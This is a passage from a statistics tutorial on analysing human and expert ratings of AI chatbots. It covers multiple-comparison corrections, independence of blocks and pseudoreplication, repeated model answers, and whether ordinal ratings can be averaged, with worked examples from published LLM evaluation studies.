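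Shaffer's method and the three-system argument both assume that if A equals B and B equals C, then A equals C. This holds if the distributions of the systems' scores differ only by a constant shift. It can fail when "equal" means that raters split evenly between two systems. Suppose four orders are equally common among raters: A-B-C, C-B-A, B-A-C and A-C-B. Half of the raters prefer A to B and half prefer B to C, yet three-quarters prefer A to C. With enough raters, the Friedman test and the sign test on A and C will both reject. The other two null hypotheses are true, but each is then tested at 0.05. These two tests are independent in this example, so the chance of at least one false positive is nearly 10%. Holm's correction keeps it below 5%, which is a good reason to use it with sign tests, even for three systems.

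### Controlling false discoveries instead

With hundreds of comparisons, controlling the probability of even one false positive can be stricter than necessary. The *false discovery rate* is the expected proportion of false positives among the rejected hypotheses, where the proportion counts as zero if none are rejected. Benjamini and Hochberg's 1995 method finds the largest *i* for which $p_{(i)}$ ≤ *i*α/*m* and rejects the hypotheses with the *i* smallest p-values. Their original proof assumed independent tests, but pairwise comparisons are not independent.

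The table gives the adjusted p-values for the worked data, with and without the erratic system D.

| Method | A and C | B and C | A and B | A and C, with D | B and C, with D | A and B, with D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | 0.023 | 0.070 | 0.117 | 0.047 | 0.141 | 0.234 |
| Holm | 0.023 | 0.047 | 0.047 | 0.047 | 0.117 | 0.156 |
| Shaffer | 0.023 | 0.023 | 0.039 | 0.047 | 0.070 | 0.117 |
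| Benjamini-Hochberg | 0.023 | 0.035 | 0.039 | 0.047 | 0.070 | 0.078 |

With more systems, it is easier to see that the methods control different error rates. Suppose there are ten systems, nine equal and one far worse. The nine comparisons with the bad system all have tiny p-values, so the tenth smallest p-value is compared with a threshold of 10 × 0.05/45 = 0.011 in Benjamini and Hochberg's method and 0.05/36 = 0.0014 in Holm's. With Benjamini and Hochberg's method, the chance of wrongly finding a difference among the nine equal systems is roughly one in five. The false discovery rate still stays low, because any false findings are counted together with the nine correct ones.

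That may be acceptable when someone is screening fifty prompts to pick ten for a closer look, but it is a poor choice for a paper comparing four chatbots, because readers will take each reported difference as a finding in its own right.

### Using the correlation between tests

Bonferroni's inequality allows for the worst possible relationship between the tests. Estimating the actual relationship can make the correction less conservative. In the simplest version, a computer shuffles the systems' labels within each block thousands of times and records the largest pairwise test statistic each time. The adjusted p-value for a pair is the proportion of shuffles whose largest statistic is at least as big as the pair's observed one. If the tests are strongly correlated, their false positives tend to occur together, so the largest statistic is less extreme and the correction is milder. Westfall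 and Young's method works this way, and Romano and Wolf's is a step-down version, similar to Holm's.

Accounting for the correlation between tests gains little when comparing pairs of systems. Nemenyi's multipliers do account for it, but for three systems the multiplier of 2.343 amounts to testing each pair at 0.019, compared with Bonferroni's 0.0167. For ten systems, the levels are 0.0016 and 0.0011. The gain can be larger when the family includes several highly correlated outcomes, such as a surgeon's scores for the clarity and completeness of the same answer.

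Simulations support this. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, tested eleven correction strategies to choose the defaults for evalstats, a Python package for evaluating AI systems. The simulated studies compared 3, 5, 10 or 20 systems on 15 to 1,000 items, with 500 simulated data sets for each setting. "Power" here means the probability that the best system differs significantly from every other one. These are the averages for ratings from 1 to 5:

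| Method | Family-wise error rate | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Nemenyi | 0.6% | 31.9% |
| Bonferroni | 2.9% | 38.2% |
| Holm | 2.9% | 39.4% |
| Shaffer | 2.9% | 40.5% |
| Romano-Wolf | 4.3% | 40.5% |
| Westfall-Young | 4.8% | 40.6% |
| Benjamini-Hochberg | 3.2% | 44.4% |

Arawjo recommends Romano and Wolf's method for 30 or more items, and Shaffer's for smaller samples or when the researcher wants to correct the p-values of a familiar test such as Wilcoxon's. Romano and Wolf's method replaces those p-values with its own. It can be unstable in small samples, and its error rate was 7.8% on pass/fail results from real benchmarks with ten items.

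The table supports either method less strongly than the recommendation might suggest. Shaffer's method has the same power as Romano and Wolf's, and Holm's is only about one percentage point behind, so a researcher who chooses Holm's because it is well known loses very little power. Only Nemenyi's method is clearly worse. Its error rate was 1.9% for continuous scores, 0.6% for five-point ratings and close to zero for pass/fail results. Ties probably explain this, since they make ranks less variable than Nemenyi's formula assumes.

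Benjamini and Hochberg's method has the highest power in the table and an error rate below 5%, but the table's error rates seem to come from simulations in which all the systems were equal. Every rejection is then false, so the false discovery rate equals the family-wise error rate. The two rates can differ when the systems aren't all equal, as in the example with nine equal systems and one bad one. Arawjo includes the method for reference only and doesn't recommend it for this purpose. The package reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items, so its defaults offer no guidance for a study with eight raters.

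Holm's and Shaffer's methods have no equally simple confidence intervals. Arawjo recommends Šidák's correction for the intervals, which widens each one to a confidence level of (1 − α)^(1/*m*), or 98.3% for three pairs. In the simulations, the intervals for all pairs contained the true differences simultaneously at least 95% of the time on average, for every type of data and sample size. These intervals can disagree with the results of Holm's method. For A and B in the worked data, the signed-rank interval with the nearest available confidence level, 98.4%, runs from −1 to 14 points. It includes zero, although the difference is significant under Holm's method. A researcher who reports both should explain that the intervals come from a stricter correction.

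### Which tests belong in the family

All of these methods need a value for *m*, so the researcher has to decide which tests to count. In the lumbar fusion study, Kara and Işık compared three chatbots on six outcomes, for a total of 18 pairwise tests. They applied Holm's correction to the three pairwise tests within each outcome, and also reported Friedman p-values Holm-corrected across the six outcomes.

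| Outcome | Friedman p | Friedman p, corrected across outcomes | Smallest pairwise p | The same, corrected within the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.158 | 0.158 | 0.035 | 0.105 |
| Overall quality | 0.002 | 0.012 | < 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Clarity | 0.021 | 0.084 | 0.012 | 0.037 |
| Completeness | 0.005 | 0.025 | 0.003 | 0.009 |
| Relevance | 0.043 | 0.129 | 0.018 | 0.053 |
| Patient safety | 0.049 | 0.129 | 0.040 | 0.120 |

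For relevance, the correction raises the p-value for the difference between ChatGPT and Claude from 0.018 to 0.053. The Friedman test is significant, but no pairwise difference is. The same happens for patient safety. In both cases, Kara and Işık say that the chatbots differ overall but that the data don't show any one to be better than another.

That is a fair reading of Holm's results, but another valid procedure gives a different answer. With only three chatbots, if their scores differ only by constant shifts, the pairs can be tested without correction once the Friedman test is significant. ChatGPT would then beat Claude on relevance, with an adjusted p-value of 0.043 (the larger of the pair's uncorrected 0.018 and the Friedman test's 0.043). A researcher has to choose between the procedures before seeing the results, because choosing the second for its 0.043 would undo the protection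 against false positives that both offer.

The choice of family, meaning which comparisons are corrected together, matters more here than the choice of method. Without any correction, 8 of the 18 pairs are significant. Holm's correction within each outcome leaves five. With all 18 in one family, only Gemini's lower overall quality than Claude's is clearly significant, and the corrected p-value for Gemini's lower completeness than ChatGPT's is almost exactly 0.05. Kara and Işık take a position between these two, keeping quality and completeness, the two outcomes whose Friedman tests remain significant after correction across outcomes, and treating the other differences as exploratory.

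Their two layers of correction don't keep the chance of any false positive across all six outcomes at 5%. If one chatbot differed and the other two were equal on every outcome, all six Friedman tests could correctly reject, but the pairwise tests would still have a 5% chance of a false positive on each outcome. If the outcomes were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 26%.

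Subgroup analyses add more tests. Kara and Işık also ran Friedman tests on three outcomes within each of five categories of question, such as wound care and medication. Two of these 15 tests were significant, with p-values of 0.034 and 0.022. If the chatbots were equal throughout, 15 tests would produce 0.75 false positives on average. Holm's correction would raise the smaller p-value to 0.33. Kara and Işık added this analysis during revision and warn readers not to conclude from it that any chatbot is better.

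Small families can be hard to justify. *PRISM* (Phan Phuoc Loc, Huynh La Viet and colleagues, 2026) compared five automated peer reviewers with human reviewers on 600 papers from three machine-learning conferences. For each automated reviewer and each metric, it applied Holm's correction to three signed-rank tests, one for each conference. Five reviewers and six metrics make 30 such families, each with up to a 5% chance of at least one false positive. If no automated reviewer differed from the humans on any metric, as many as 1.5 families would contain a false positive on average. Many of the reported differences are significant at 0.001 and would probably remain significant in a much larger family, but those just below 0.05 are doubtful.

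Contrary to what they say, grouping the tests this way does not ensure that a significant result reflects a consistent ability rather than success at one conference. One of the systems, CycleReviewer, scored significantly below the humans on novelty at one conference but not at the other two, and Holm's correction is designed to allow such isolated findings. A claim of consistency needs a significant result at all three conferences. It requires no correction because, if any of the three null hypotheses is true, the test of that hypothesis alone limits the chance of wrongly claiming consistency to 5%.

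Researchers can also make the family smaller by making fewer comparisons. *URL Extraction from Scholarly Documents* (2026) compares 63 formats and combinations of formats for extracting web addresses from 200 papers. Comparing every pair would take 1,953 tests. The study instead compares the best single format with each of the other 62 options and applies Holm's correction to those 62 tests, separately for each metric. However, it chose this baseline because it performed best on the same data, so some of the baseline's lead is probably luck. This biases the tests toward finding other options worse than the baseline and against finding them better. Fixing the baseline in advance would avoid this bias.

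The claim the researcher wants to make is the best guide to which tests form a family. If any one of six outcomes would be enough to call one chatbot better, the tests for all six belong in one family. If the researcher names accuracy as the main outcome before collecting data, the three pairwise comparisons on accuracy can form their own family, and the other outcomes become secondary.

### Leaving exploratory comparisons uncorrected

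Some researchers prefer not to correct. In *When AI Gives Advice*, Kumar, Chahal and colleagues (2026) asked people who give advice for a living, such as teachers and fitness coaches, to judge replies from Reddit users, GPT-4o and GPT-5 to Reddit posts about self-discipline. Kumar and colleagues registered their comparisons in advance but also declared them exploratory. They reported uncorrected p-values because they considered the outcomes conceptually distinct and thought the effect sizes and overall pattern mattered more than any single test.

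Leaving p-values uncorrected has some merit. A correction makes it easier to miss real differences, and in early research missing one may do more harm than reporting a false one that the next study will expose. Readers who know the number of tests can also apply Bonferroni's correction themselves. Another option is a mixed model with partial pooling, which pulls uncertain estimates towards each other instead of raising the p-values.

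But readers rarely treat such results as leads. The abstract of the advice study reports that GPT-4o beat GPT-5 on every metric except sycophancy, without calling the finding exploratory. The study gives direct tests between the two models for the two rankings and for how often judges thought a reply came from an AI, with *t* statistics of −0.46, 1.78 and 2.03. Only the last is significant, with a p-value of about 0.044, and correcting for these three tests would raise it to 0.13. A comparison that the researchers planned in advance, tested at 0.05 and put in the abstract looks confirmatory, even if the methods section calls it exploratory. Leaving the p-values uncorrected is easier to defend when the conclusions are also presented as tentative.

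### Correcting twice

An analyst can raise the p-values or lower the threshold, but not both. Khan, D'Souza and colleagues (2026) explain this mistake in *Human and LLM Facilitation in Collaborative Design Meetings*, where they compared a language model's contributions with those of human project managers on five measures, using signed-rank tests and Bonferroni's correction. One measure, the density of hedging and empathetic words, had a raw p-value of 0.00415. The difference is significant whether the raw value is compared with 0.05/5 = 0.01 or the adjusted value, 0.021, is compared with 0.05. Comparing 0.021 with 0.01 would wrongly make it non-significant, because that amounts to testing the raw value at 0.002, as if there were 25 measures.

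In the worked data, this mistake would leave no significant differences, because the smallest adjusted p-value, 0.023, is above 0.0167. Even A and C would no longer differ significantly, although all eight raters preferred A. The mistake is easy to make because some software corrects p-values by default, as R's function for pairwise Wilcoxon tests does with Holm's correction. Papers should therefore state whether their p-values are raw or adjusted, the correction method, the number of tests in the family, and the threshold.

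## Which scores count as independent observations

The Friedman and signed-rank tests both assume that the blocks are independent. When blocks are positively correlated, the tests' p-values are usually too small, and Holm's correction can't fix that. In the worked data, each row came from a different rater, so it was reasonable to count the rows as eight independent blocks.

Suppose instead that four people had each scored two questions. The first person supplied rows 1 and 2, the second rows 3 and 4, and so on. An analyst who still counts eight blocks gets the same exact Friedman p-value as before, 0.00086. An analyst who first averages each person's two rows has four blocks. The first person now puts B ahead of A, by 64.5 to 63.5, and the Friedman statistic falls to 4.5, with an exact p-value of 0.125. The detail lost in averaging may explain part of the change, but four people also provide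 less evidence about people in general than eight do.

Hurlbert (1984), in *Pseudoreplication and the Design of Ecological Field Experiments*, coined the term *pseudoreplication* for treating linked observations as independent. One example is a study of whether maple leaves rot faster at a depth of 1 metre or 10 metres in a lake. If the researcher puts eight bags of leaves at just one spot at each depth, a significant result shows only that the two spots differ, and two spots at the same depth might have differed just as much. Hurlbert found pseudoreplication in 27% of 176 ecological experiments, and in 48% of those that used statistical tests.

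Education researchers had already encountered this problem. The James Lind Library quotes Lindquist's criticism of experiments that assigned teaching methods to ten whole schools but calculated the error as if the researchers had sampled pupils individually.

### What happens when every pair is a block

Suppose *R* raters score every system on each of *I* items. The analyst can use the rater, the item or each rater-item pair as the block. The last choice gives the most blocks, *RI*, and usually the smallest p-values. To see what is wrong with it, write rater *r*'s score for system A minus their score for system B on item *i* as

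$$D_{ri} = \delta + u_r + v_i + e_{ri}$$

where $\delta$ is the overall difference between the systems. The rater part, $u_r$, isn't leniency, which cancels when we subtract one score from the other. It is a rater's consistent preference for one system, such as that of a surgeon who likes long answers and therefore favours the wordier chatbot on every question. The item part, $v_i$, is the extent to which one system does unusually well on that item in every rater's eyes. The rest, $e_{ri}$, is noise.

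If the raters and items are random samples, the average of all the differences has variance

$$\frac{\sigma_u^2}{R} + \frac{\sigma_v^2}{I} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{RI}$$

With 5 raters, 10 items and variances of 0.1 for raters, 0.1 for items and 0.8 for the residual, the variance of the mean difference is 0.02 + 0.01 + 0.016 = 0.046. The 50 pairs therefore estimate the mean about as precisely as 22 independent observations would. An analyst who treats the pairs as independent divides the total variance of 1 by 50 and gets 0.02, less than half the true value. A *t*-test with a nominal error rate of 5% then gives a false positive about 20% of the time. For normally distributed differences, the rate is about 19% with the signed-rank test and 15% with the sign test.

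Adding questions makes this worse because it doesn't average out the raters' preferences. With 5 raters and 100 questions, the true variance is 0.0226, but an analyst who counts 500 independent pairs gets 0.002, and the test is wrong more than half the time.

Counting every pair is defensible if the researcher wants to draw conclusions only about these five raters and ten questions. Their preferences and quirks are then part of the difference to be measured, and only the noise counts as error. The noise contributes 0.016, so the test is then slightly conservative.

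### Fifty observations from five surgeons

Krueckel, Szymski and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Quality Assessment of Artificial Intelligence in Patient Education on Platelet-Rich Plasma*, treated each rater-question pair as a block. In April 2024 they asked ChatGPT-3.5, ChatGPT-4 and Gemini ten common patient questions about platelet-rich plasma, a treatment for joint and tendon problems. Five orthopaedic surgeons sorted the answers into four quality categories without knowing which model wrote each one. ChatGPT-3.5 got the top category in 70% of its ratings, ChatGPT-4 in 40% and Gemini in 22%. A Friedman test on "50 matched observations" gave p = 0.0021.

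The matching is sound because in each block one surgeon compares three answers to the same question, but it is unclear how many of the blocks are independent. A p-value of 0.0021 corresponds to a Friedman statistic of about 12.3, roughly twice the 5.99 needed for significance. The result would therefore remain significant unless dependence between blocks had more than doubled the statistic. In the example above, the variance of the average was 2.3 times what the analyst assumed, and the inflation would be somewhat smaller for ranks.

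We can't calculate the factor for this study from the published figures. Fleiss' kappa for the surgeons was only 0.09, where 0 means agreement no better than chance, which suggests that they seldom agreed that a particular answer was good or bad. The item part may therefore be small. But agreement would also be low if each surgeon had a different favourite chatbot, and the rater part would then be large. The p-value is probably too small for a claim about surgeons and questions in general, though ChatGPT-3.5's lead may well be real. A Friedman test with the ten questions as blocks would be an easy check.

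*No significant differences between large language model prompting strategies and human experts* compares summaries of medical guidance on knee rehabilitation. Its stated limitations include uncertainty about "the most appropriate independent unit of analysis".

### Averaging over questions or over raters

Analysts who use rank tests usually deal with this by averaging scores before ranking. They can average each rater's scores over the questions and use raters as blocks, or average each answer's scores over the raters and use questions as blocks. The table shows both approaches for the example with 5 raters and 10 questions, where the true variance is 0.046. The last column gives the false-positive rate of a nominal 5% *t*-test for claims about new raters and new questions.

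| Block | Number of blocks | Variance the test allows for | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater-question pair | 50 | about 0.02 | 20% |
| Question, averaged over raters | 10 | 0.026 | 12% |
| Rater, averaged over questions | 5 | 0.036 | 7% |

With questions as blocks, the test estimates its error from the scatter among the ten question averages. A surgeon's preference for long answers shifts all ten averages equally, so it adds nothing to the scatter. The result therefore applies to new questions of the same kind judged by the same raters, while a test with raters as blocks gives a result that applies to new raters judging the same questions. The by-rater test does better in the table only because the five raters contribute more to the true variance than the ten questions do. With 30 raters and 5 questions, the by-question test would do better.

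Kara and Işık averaged the scores from their three surgeons and used the 30 questions as blocks, rather than claiming 90 matched observations for each outcome. Their finding that Gemini gave lower-quality answers therefore extends to similar questions, but only as those three surgeons would judge them.

Studies with few raters have little choice but to block by question. Three raters are too few blocks for a signed-rank test to reach significance, and expert raters are expensive. According to the review *Analyzing evaluation methods for large language models in the medical field*, most studies of this kind used two. An analysis by rater is useless with two raters, so the honest course is to block by question and say that the conclusion depends on those raters.

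### The fixed-effect fallacy

Herbert Clark's *The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy* (1973) describes a common version of this mistake. Psychologists who compared people's responses to two classes of words used to treat the participants as a sample from a population but the words as fixed, as though any repetition of the study would use the same words. They then drew conclusions about language in general. *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing* (Barr, Levy and colleagues, 2013) summarises Clark's objection that words have idiosyncrasies just as people do, so an analysis must allow for both. Studies of medical chatbots tend to make the reverse mistake, treating the questions as a sample and the surgeons as fixed.

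Barr and colleagues measured false-positive rates in simulated experiments in which 24 participants responded to 12 or 24 items. Every item appeared in both conditions, and the conditions had no true average difference. Analysis by participant alone gave false positives in 17.6% of the experiments with 12 items and 13.9% of those with 24. Many psychologists had responded to Clark by requiring significance in two analyses, one by participant and one by item. In the simulations, this requirement reduced the rates to 5.7% and 7.2%. Forster and Dickinson (1976), in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, had already shown that either analysis alone could give false positives at ten times the intended rate in extreme cases, and that requiring significance in both didn't fully solve the problem.

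Clark's own proposal combines the F statistics from the two analyses into one:

$$\min F' = \frac{F_1 F_2}{F_1 + F_2}$$

In the example with 5 raters and 10 questions, let *d* be the average difference between two systems. The by-rater analysis gives $F_1 = d^2/0.036$ and the by-question analysis gives $F_2 = d^2/0.026$, so min F′ is $d^2/0.062$. The denominator should be 0.046, but adding the two analyses counts the noise variance of 0.016 twice, which makes the method cautious. In Barr and colleagues' simulations, its false-positive rate was about 3%.

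Min F′ requires ANOVA, but an analyst who wants to use only rank tests can run one Friedman test by rater and another by question, and require both to be significant. For most data, a mixed model with crossed random effects for raters and questions is better.

### Throwing away the pairing

Barr and colleagues give an example in which linked observations cause two opposite problems. A pet-food company gives a cat one recipe in the morning and another in the evening, every day for 28 days. An unpaired *t*-test on the 56 meals gives p = 0.09. But there were only seven cats, so the company has learned less about cats in general than it would have from 56 independent meals. On the other hand, the unpaired test ignores the fact that each cat ate both recipes.

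For *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions*, Draelos, Afreen and colleagues (2025) put the same 222 questions to Claude, Gemini, GPT-4o and Llama in late 2024. One physician rated all four answers to each question from 1 to 5, in random order, and marked each as acceptable or problematic. The data are therefore paired by question, but Draelos and colleagues used tests for independent groups. They analysed the ratings with the Kruskal-Wallis test (H = 40.5, p < 0.0001) and Dunn's test, and the proportions of problematic answers with a chi-squared test and *z*-tests.

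Ignoring the pairing usually makes a test too cautious, because differences in difficulty between questions then count as noise. If the scores of each pair of chatbots had a correlation of 0.3, a Kruskal-Wallis test at the nominal 5% level would give a false positive only about 1% of the time when comparing four equally good chatbots. Ignoring the pairing therefore doesn't cast doubt on the very small overall p-value, but the study could have missed some differences between individual chatbots.

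A paired test would probably have changed which differences between chatbots were significant in the study by Draelos and colleagues. They report correlations of 0.26 to 0.38 between the chatbots' acceptable-or-problematic marks, which is enough to estimate the paired results. For marks with only two values, the sign test is called McNemar's test, and it uses only the questions on which exactly one of the two chatbots gave a problematic answer. GPT-4o gave 70 problematic answers and Llama 96, a difference that wasn't significant in the study (p = 0.065 after Bonferroni correction). With correlations in the reported range, McNemar's test would give a corrected p-value between about 0.009 and 0.021. Claude gave 48 problematic answers, and the corrected p-value for its comparison with GPT-4o would fall from 0.11 to between 0.02 and 0.04, although an exact version of the test might leave it just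 above 0.05.

The paired version still treats the 222 questions as independent. Fifteen physicians shared them, about 15 each, so a physician who consistently preferred one chatbot would link the results for all the questions they judged. With the variances from the earlier example, the true variance of the average difference would be about 2.4 times what 222 independent questions would give. Ignoring this shifts the p-values in the opposite direction from ignoring the pairing, and the published results don't show which effect is larger.

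Automated tests of language models can lose power in the same way. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends analysing the differences between models item by item instead of comparing their total scores. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) calculates the benefit for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. If two models each solve about half the problems, an unpaired comparison needs a gap of about 11 percentage points for significance at the 0.05 level, while a paired one typically needs about 8.

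### Asking the same question more than once

A language model can give a different answer each time it receives the same question. Most of the studies described here asked each question only once, so their data include any answer that happened to be unusually good or bad. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, compare treating one answer as representative to the fixed-effect fallacy. Adding raters doesn't reduce this chance variation, because they all read the same answer. The item part of the formula above includes the variation but doesn't show it separately.

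Wang separated *prediction noise*, the variation between a model's answers to the same question, from *data noise*, which comes from the choice of questions. In paired comparisons across many benchmarks, prediction noise was usually larger. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard error from data noise was typically less than half that from prediction noise. In the HumanEval example, combining pairing with averaging over repeated answers reduces the gap needed for significance to between 2 and 4 points.

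The balance between prediction noise and data noise depends on the model's temperature, which controls how random its answers are. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, prediction noise dominated at a temperature of 0.8 and data noise at 0.2. Wang used only tests with right and wrong answers, so the results may not apply to experts' ratings. The medical review mentioned above reports that 90% to 100% of answers were reproducible in studies where this was checked, which suggests less prediction noise in that field. But even a few changed answers can affect a comparison between two nearly equal chatbots.

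If each system answers every question *G* times and every rater scores every answer, the variance of the average difference becomes

$$\frac{\sigma_u^2}{R} + \frac{\sigma_q^2}{I} + \frac{\sigma_g^2}{IG} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{RIG}$$

where $\sigma_q^2$ comes from the questions and $\sigma_g^2$ from the luck of individual answers. Suppose that the item variance of 0.1 consists of 0.04 from questions and 0.06 from luck. Asking each of the ten questions four times lowers the variance from 0.046 to 0.0295. Asking 40 different questions once takes the same number of ratings and lowers it to 0.0265. New questions are therefore the better use of the raters' time, if the researcher can find enough good ones. Repeated answers are worth more when questions are scarce, or when the raters are cheap because they are language models.

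The analyst should average the scores for repeated answers to the same question before ranking, because the repeats are not independent observations. The repeats also need to cover the same questions as the ratings. *Large language models show distinct multidimensional performance profiles and variable reproducibility*, a study of bone stress injuries, reports expert ratings of answers to ten questions but tests reproducibility on nine others. The reproducibility test shows how stable the models are in general, but it doesn't make the ratings for the first ten questions more precise.

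Variants of one question are linked too. GSM-Symbolic is a test of mathematical reasoning with 5,000 problems, which its creators made by changing the names and numbers in 100 originals, 50 times each. They reported that 25 language models did consistently worse on the variants and suggested that the models' reasoning was limited. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the models with a mixed model that linked each original to its variants. They estimated uncertainty by resampling whole groups of linked problems instead of single answers. Only 8 of the 20 models showed a significant change.

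The other 12 may still have got slightly worse, since 100 groups are too few to detect a small change. But a decline in many models is weaker evidence than it seems, because they all answered the same problems. Długosz and colleagues found that the variants contained larger numbers than the originals, which could have made them harder for many models at once.

### When the models are the sample

Researchers comparing particular chatbots don't usually treat them as a sample. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) treats items and prompt wordings as random because others might have been drawn, but models as fixed because researchers choose them deliberately. Researchers with a different question can use the models as blocks.

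In *Evaluating AI Alignment in LLMs*, Lau, Low and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models agree on what matters for an AI system to function well. They asked each of 11 models to rank six themes, such as performance and social good, 20 times. All the models put agency last every time, so Lau and colleagues left it out of the test. They averaged each model's 20 rankings and ran a Friedman test on the other five themes with 11 blocks, which gave a statistic of 31.54 and a Kendall's W of 0.717. Counting all 220 rankings as blocks, with the same level of agreement, would have made the statistic 20 times as large, even though there were still only 11 models. In a later part of the study, which compared 75 models with 376 people, they again averaged each model's ten repeated answers into one result.

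Averaging each model's repeated answers removes the dependence among those answers, but not the dependence between models. Models from one company, or models trained on much the same text, may agree for reasons that have little to do with language models in general. Lau and colleagues could therefore claim at most eleven independent blocks, and the real number may be smaller.

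## Whether ratings can be analysed as numbers

Kara and Işık treated ratings as numbers when they averaged their three surgeons' scores for each answer. A 3 and a 5 are equivalent to two 4s only if the step from 3 to 4 equals the step from 4 to 5. *Metric* methods, such as the *t*-test, ANOVA and ordinary linear regression, assume equal steps throughout the scale.

Researchers disagree about how much harm it does to analyse ratings with metric methods, which treat them as numbers. Liddell and Kruschke (2018), in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, searched three leading psychology journals for articles that mentioned Likert scales, which measure agreement. All the articles that analysed ordinal data (68, according to *Ordinal Models*) used a metric method.

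### False alarms, misses and reversals

Liddell and Kruschke assume that a rater has a continuous impression of quality and reports it by choosing a category. Impressions can extend beyond the ends of the scale, so good and very good answers may both get a 5. As a result, if one system's quality varies more than the other's, the system with the higher average quality can get the lower average rating.

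Suppose two AI systems give answers whose hidden quality is normally distributed. The steady system has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1, and the erratic system has a mean of 4.5 and a standard deviation of 3. Raters give a 5 to any answer whose hidden quality is above 4.5, a 4 to any between 3.5 and 4.5, and so on down to a 1 for any below 1.5.

| System | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Hidden mean | Average rating |
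|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 1% | 6% | 24% | 38% | 31% | 4.0 | 3.93 |
| Erratic | 16% | 9% | 12% | 13% | 50% | 4.5 | 3.72 |

The erratic system is half a point better in hidden quality but about 0.2 points worse in average rating. Some of its answers have a hidden quality far above 4.5 but can only be rated 5, which lowers its average rating. The bottom of the scale has the opposite effect, because an answer with a hidden quality far below 1.5 is still rated 1. This gain is smaller than the loss because the mean is closer to the top of the scale than to the bottom.

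The other two errors arise in the same way. If the erratic system's hidden mean were 4.0, the same as the steady system's, its average rating would be 3.49 and the steady system's would be 3.93, so a large study would report a difference even though the hidden means are equal. If the erratic system's hidden mean were 5.0, both systems would average 3.93, and the study would miss the one-point difference between their hidden means. *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models* shows all three errors on one graph of the average rating against the hidden mean and standard deviation.

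Liddell and Kruschke also found that averaging several ratings doesn't solve the problem. More ratings would bring the two averages closer to 3.93 and 3.72, which would make an analyst more confident of the wrong order.

The steps between cut-points in this example are equal, so unequal steps can't explain the reversal. Bürkner and Vuorre (2019) list three reasons why metric methods fail, which are unequal steps (the most important, in their view), non-normal ratings, and unequal variances of the hidden variable. The variances matter more for the direction of a comparison between two systems. If both hidden distributions are normal with the same spread, the system with the higher mean has a larger share of answers above each cut-point, wherever the cut-points are, so its average rating is also higher.

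### What order alone can settle

Lumley (2025), in *Ordinal data*, accepts that the codes for ordinal categories are arbitrary but argues that comparing two sets of ratings usually requires a trade-off that order alone can't settle. We can know that a death is worse than a heart attack without knowing whether it is worse than two heart attacks, or fifty. Similarly, we can know that a 5 is better than a 4 without knowing how many extra 5s make up for one extra 1.

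The exception is *stochastic dominance*, where one system's share of ratings at or above each level is at least as large as the other's. Its average is then at least as high under any codes that keep the categories in order. Neither system in the table above dominates, because the erratic one gets more 5s and also more 1s.

Real ratings can cross in this way too. Kruschke (2021) compares Amazon customers' one-to-five-star ratings of two films, with 523 ratings for the first and 543 for the second.

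| Stars | First film | Second film |
|---|---|---|
| 2 or more | 79% | 87% |
| 3 or more | 67% | 79% |
| 4 or more | 57% | 62% |
| 5 | 40% | 35% |

The second film has a higher average rating than the first, 3.63 against 3.43, and a *t*-test gives p = 0.03. Kruschke calls that result misleading. In a model with hidden normal distributions, the films have similar means but opinion of the first is more divided. With the outer cut-points at 1.5 and 4.5, matching only the shares of one-star and five-star ratings gives hidden means of about 3.8 for the first film and 3.7 for the second, with standard deviations of 2.8 and 2.0. Recoding five stars as 10 would also put the first film ahead, by 5.43 to 5.38.

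Switching to a rank test doesn't avoid the trade-off. A rank test gives the same result however the analyst codes the categories, but only because it replaces the codes with ranks and then does arithmetic on those. Lumley therefore calls such tests distribution-free but not ordinal. The Friedman test, for example, treats a move from third place to second as equal to a move from second to first. This assumption is about places rather than rating categories, but it still determines how a few bad results weigh against several good ones.

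Schnuerch, Haaf and colleagues (2022), in *Meaningful Comparisons With Ordinal-Scale Items*, make a similar argument with an invented survey of how often people feel sad. Among the Marines, 40% answer "never" and 30% "always", compared with 5% and 20% of the students. The students have the higher average, but saying that they are sadder would hide the large group of Marines who are always sad. Schnuerch and colleagues suggest testing for dominance before comparing averages. They compare four models, in which the distributions are identical, differ by a constant shift on a hidden scale, differ in any way that preserves dominance, or differ without restriction. These models have no terms for raters who score both conditions, so they would need to be extended for most comparisons of AI systems. A simpler check is to make a table of cumulative percentages, like the one for the films, and see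 whether the columns cross.

### Where the two sides conflict

In much of the dispute, the two sides are addressing different questions. Liddell and Kruschke show that average ratings can misrepresent hidden means, while defenders of averages mostly claim that the tests work well for comparing average ratings. In large samples, averages are approximately normal even when the ratings aren't, and Derrick and White found that the paired *t*-test kept its intended false-positive rate on five-point scales. Both sides can be right. In the film example, the average number of stars probably does differ, as the *t*-test indicates, whether or not that average measures what the researcher cares about.

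Liddell and Kruschke's position is also compatible with most of Lumley's. If the hidden distributions are normal, the reversals they describe between two systems occur only when the spreads differ, and in these cases the order of the ratings alone can't determine which system is better. Liddell and Kruschke compare the hidden means, which is one way of making the trade-off, but a hospital choosing a chatbot might reasonably make it differently. It might prefer the steady system in the example, which gets a 1 or a 2 for 7% of its answers, to the erratic one, which gets them for 25%. The hidden mean also depends on how far above 4.5 the erratic system's best answers lie. The ratings can't show this directly because all those answers got a 5, so the result depends on the assumed shape of the distribution.

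Sources disagree on whether averages are safe as a routine choice. Jones (2021) reports the older view that linear regression loses little in interpretation or fit when a scale has five or more levels, but also cites Liddell and Kruschke's evidence of serious errors. The older view is reasonable when two systems' ratings have a similar spread and few reach the ends of the scale. Relying on it is much less safe for medical chatbots, which often get the top mark for most of their answers. Sources also disagree over the claim that averages of ordinal ratings are meaningless but rank tests are not. If Lumley is right, both depend on a choice of scores.

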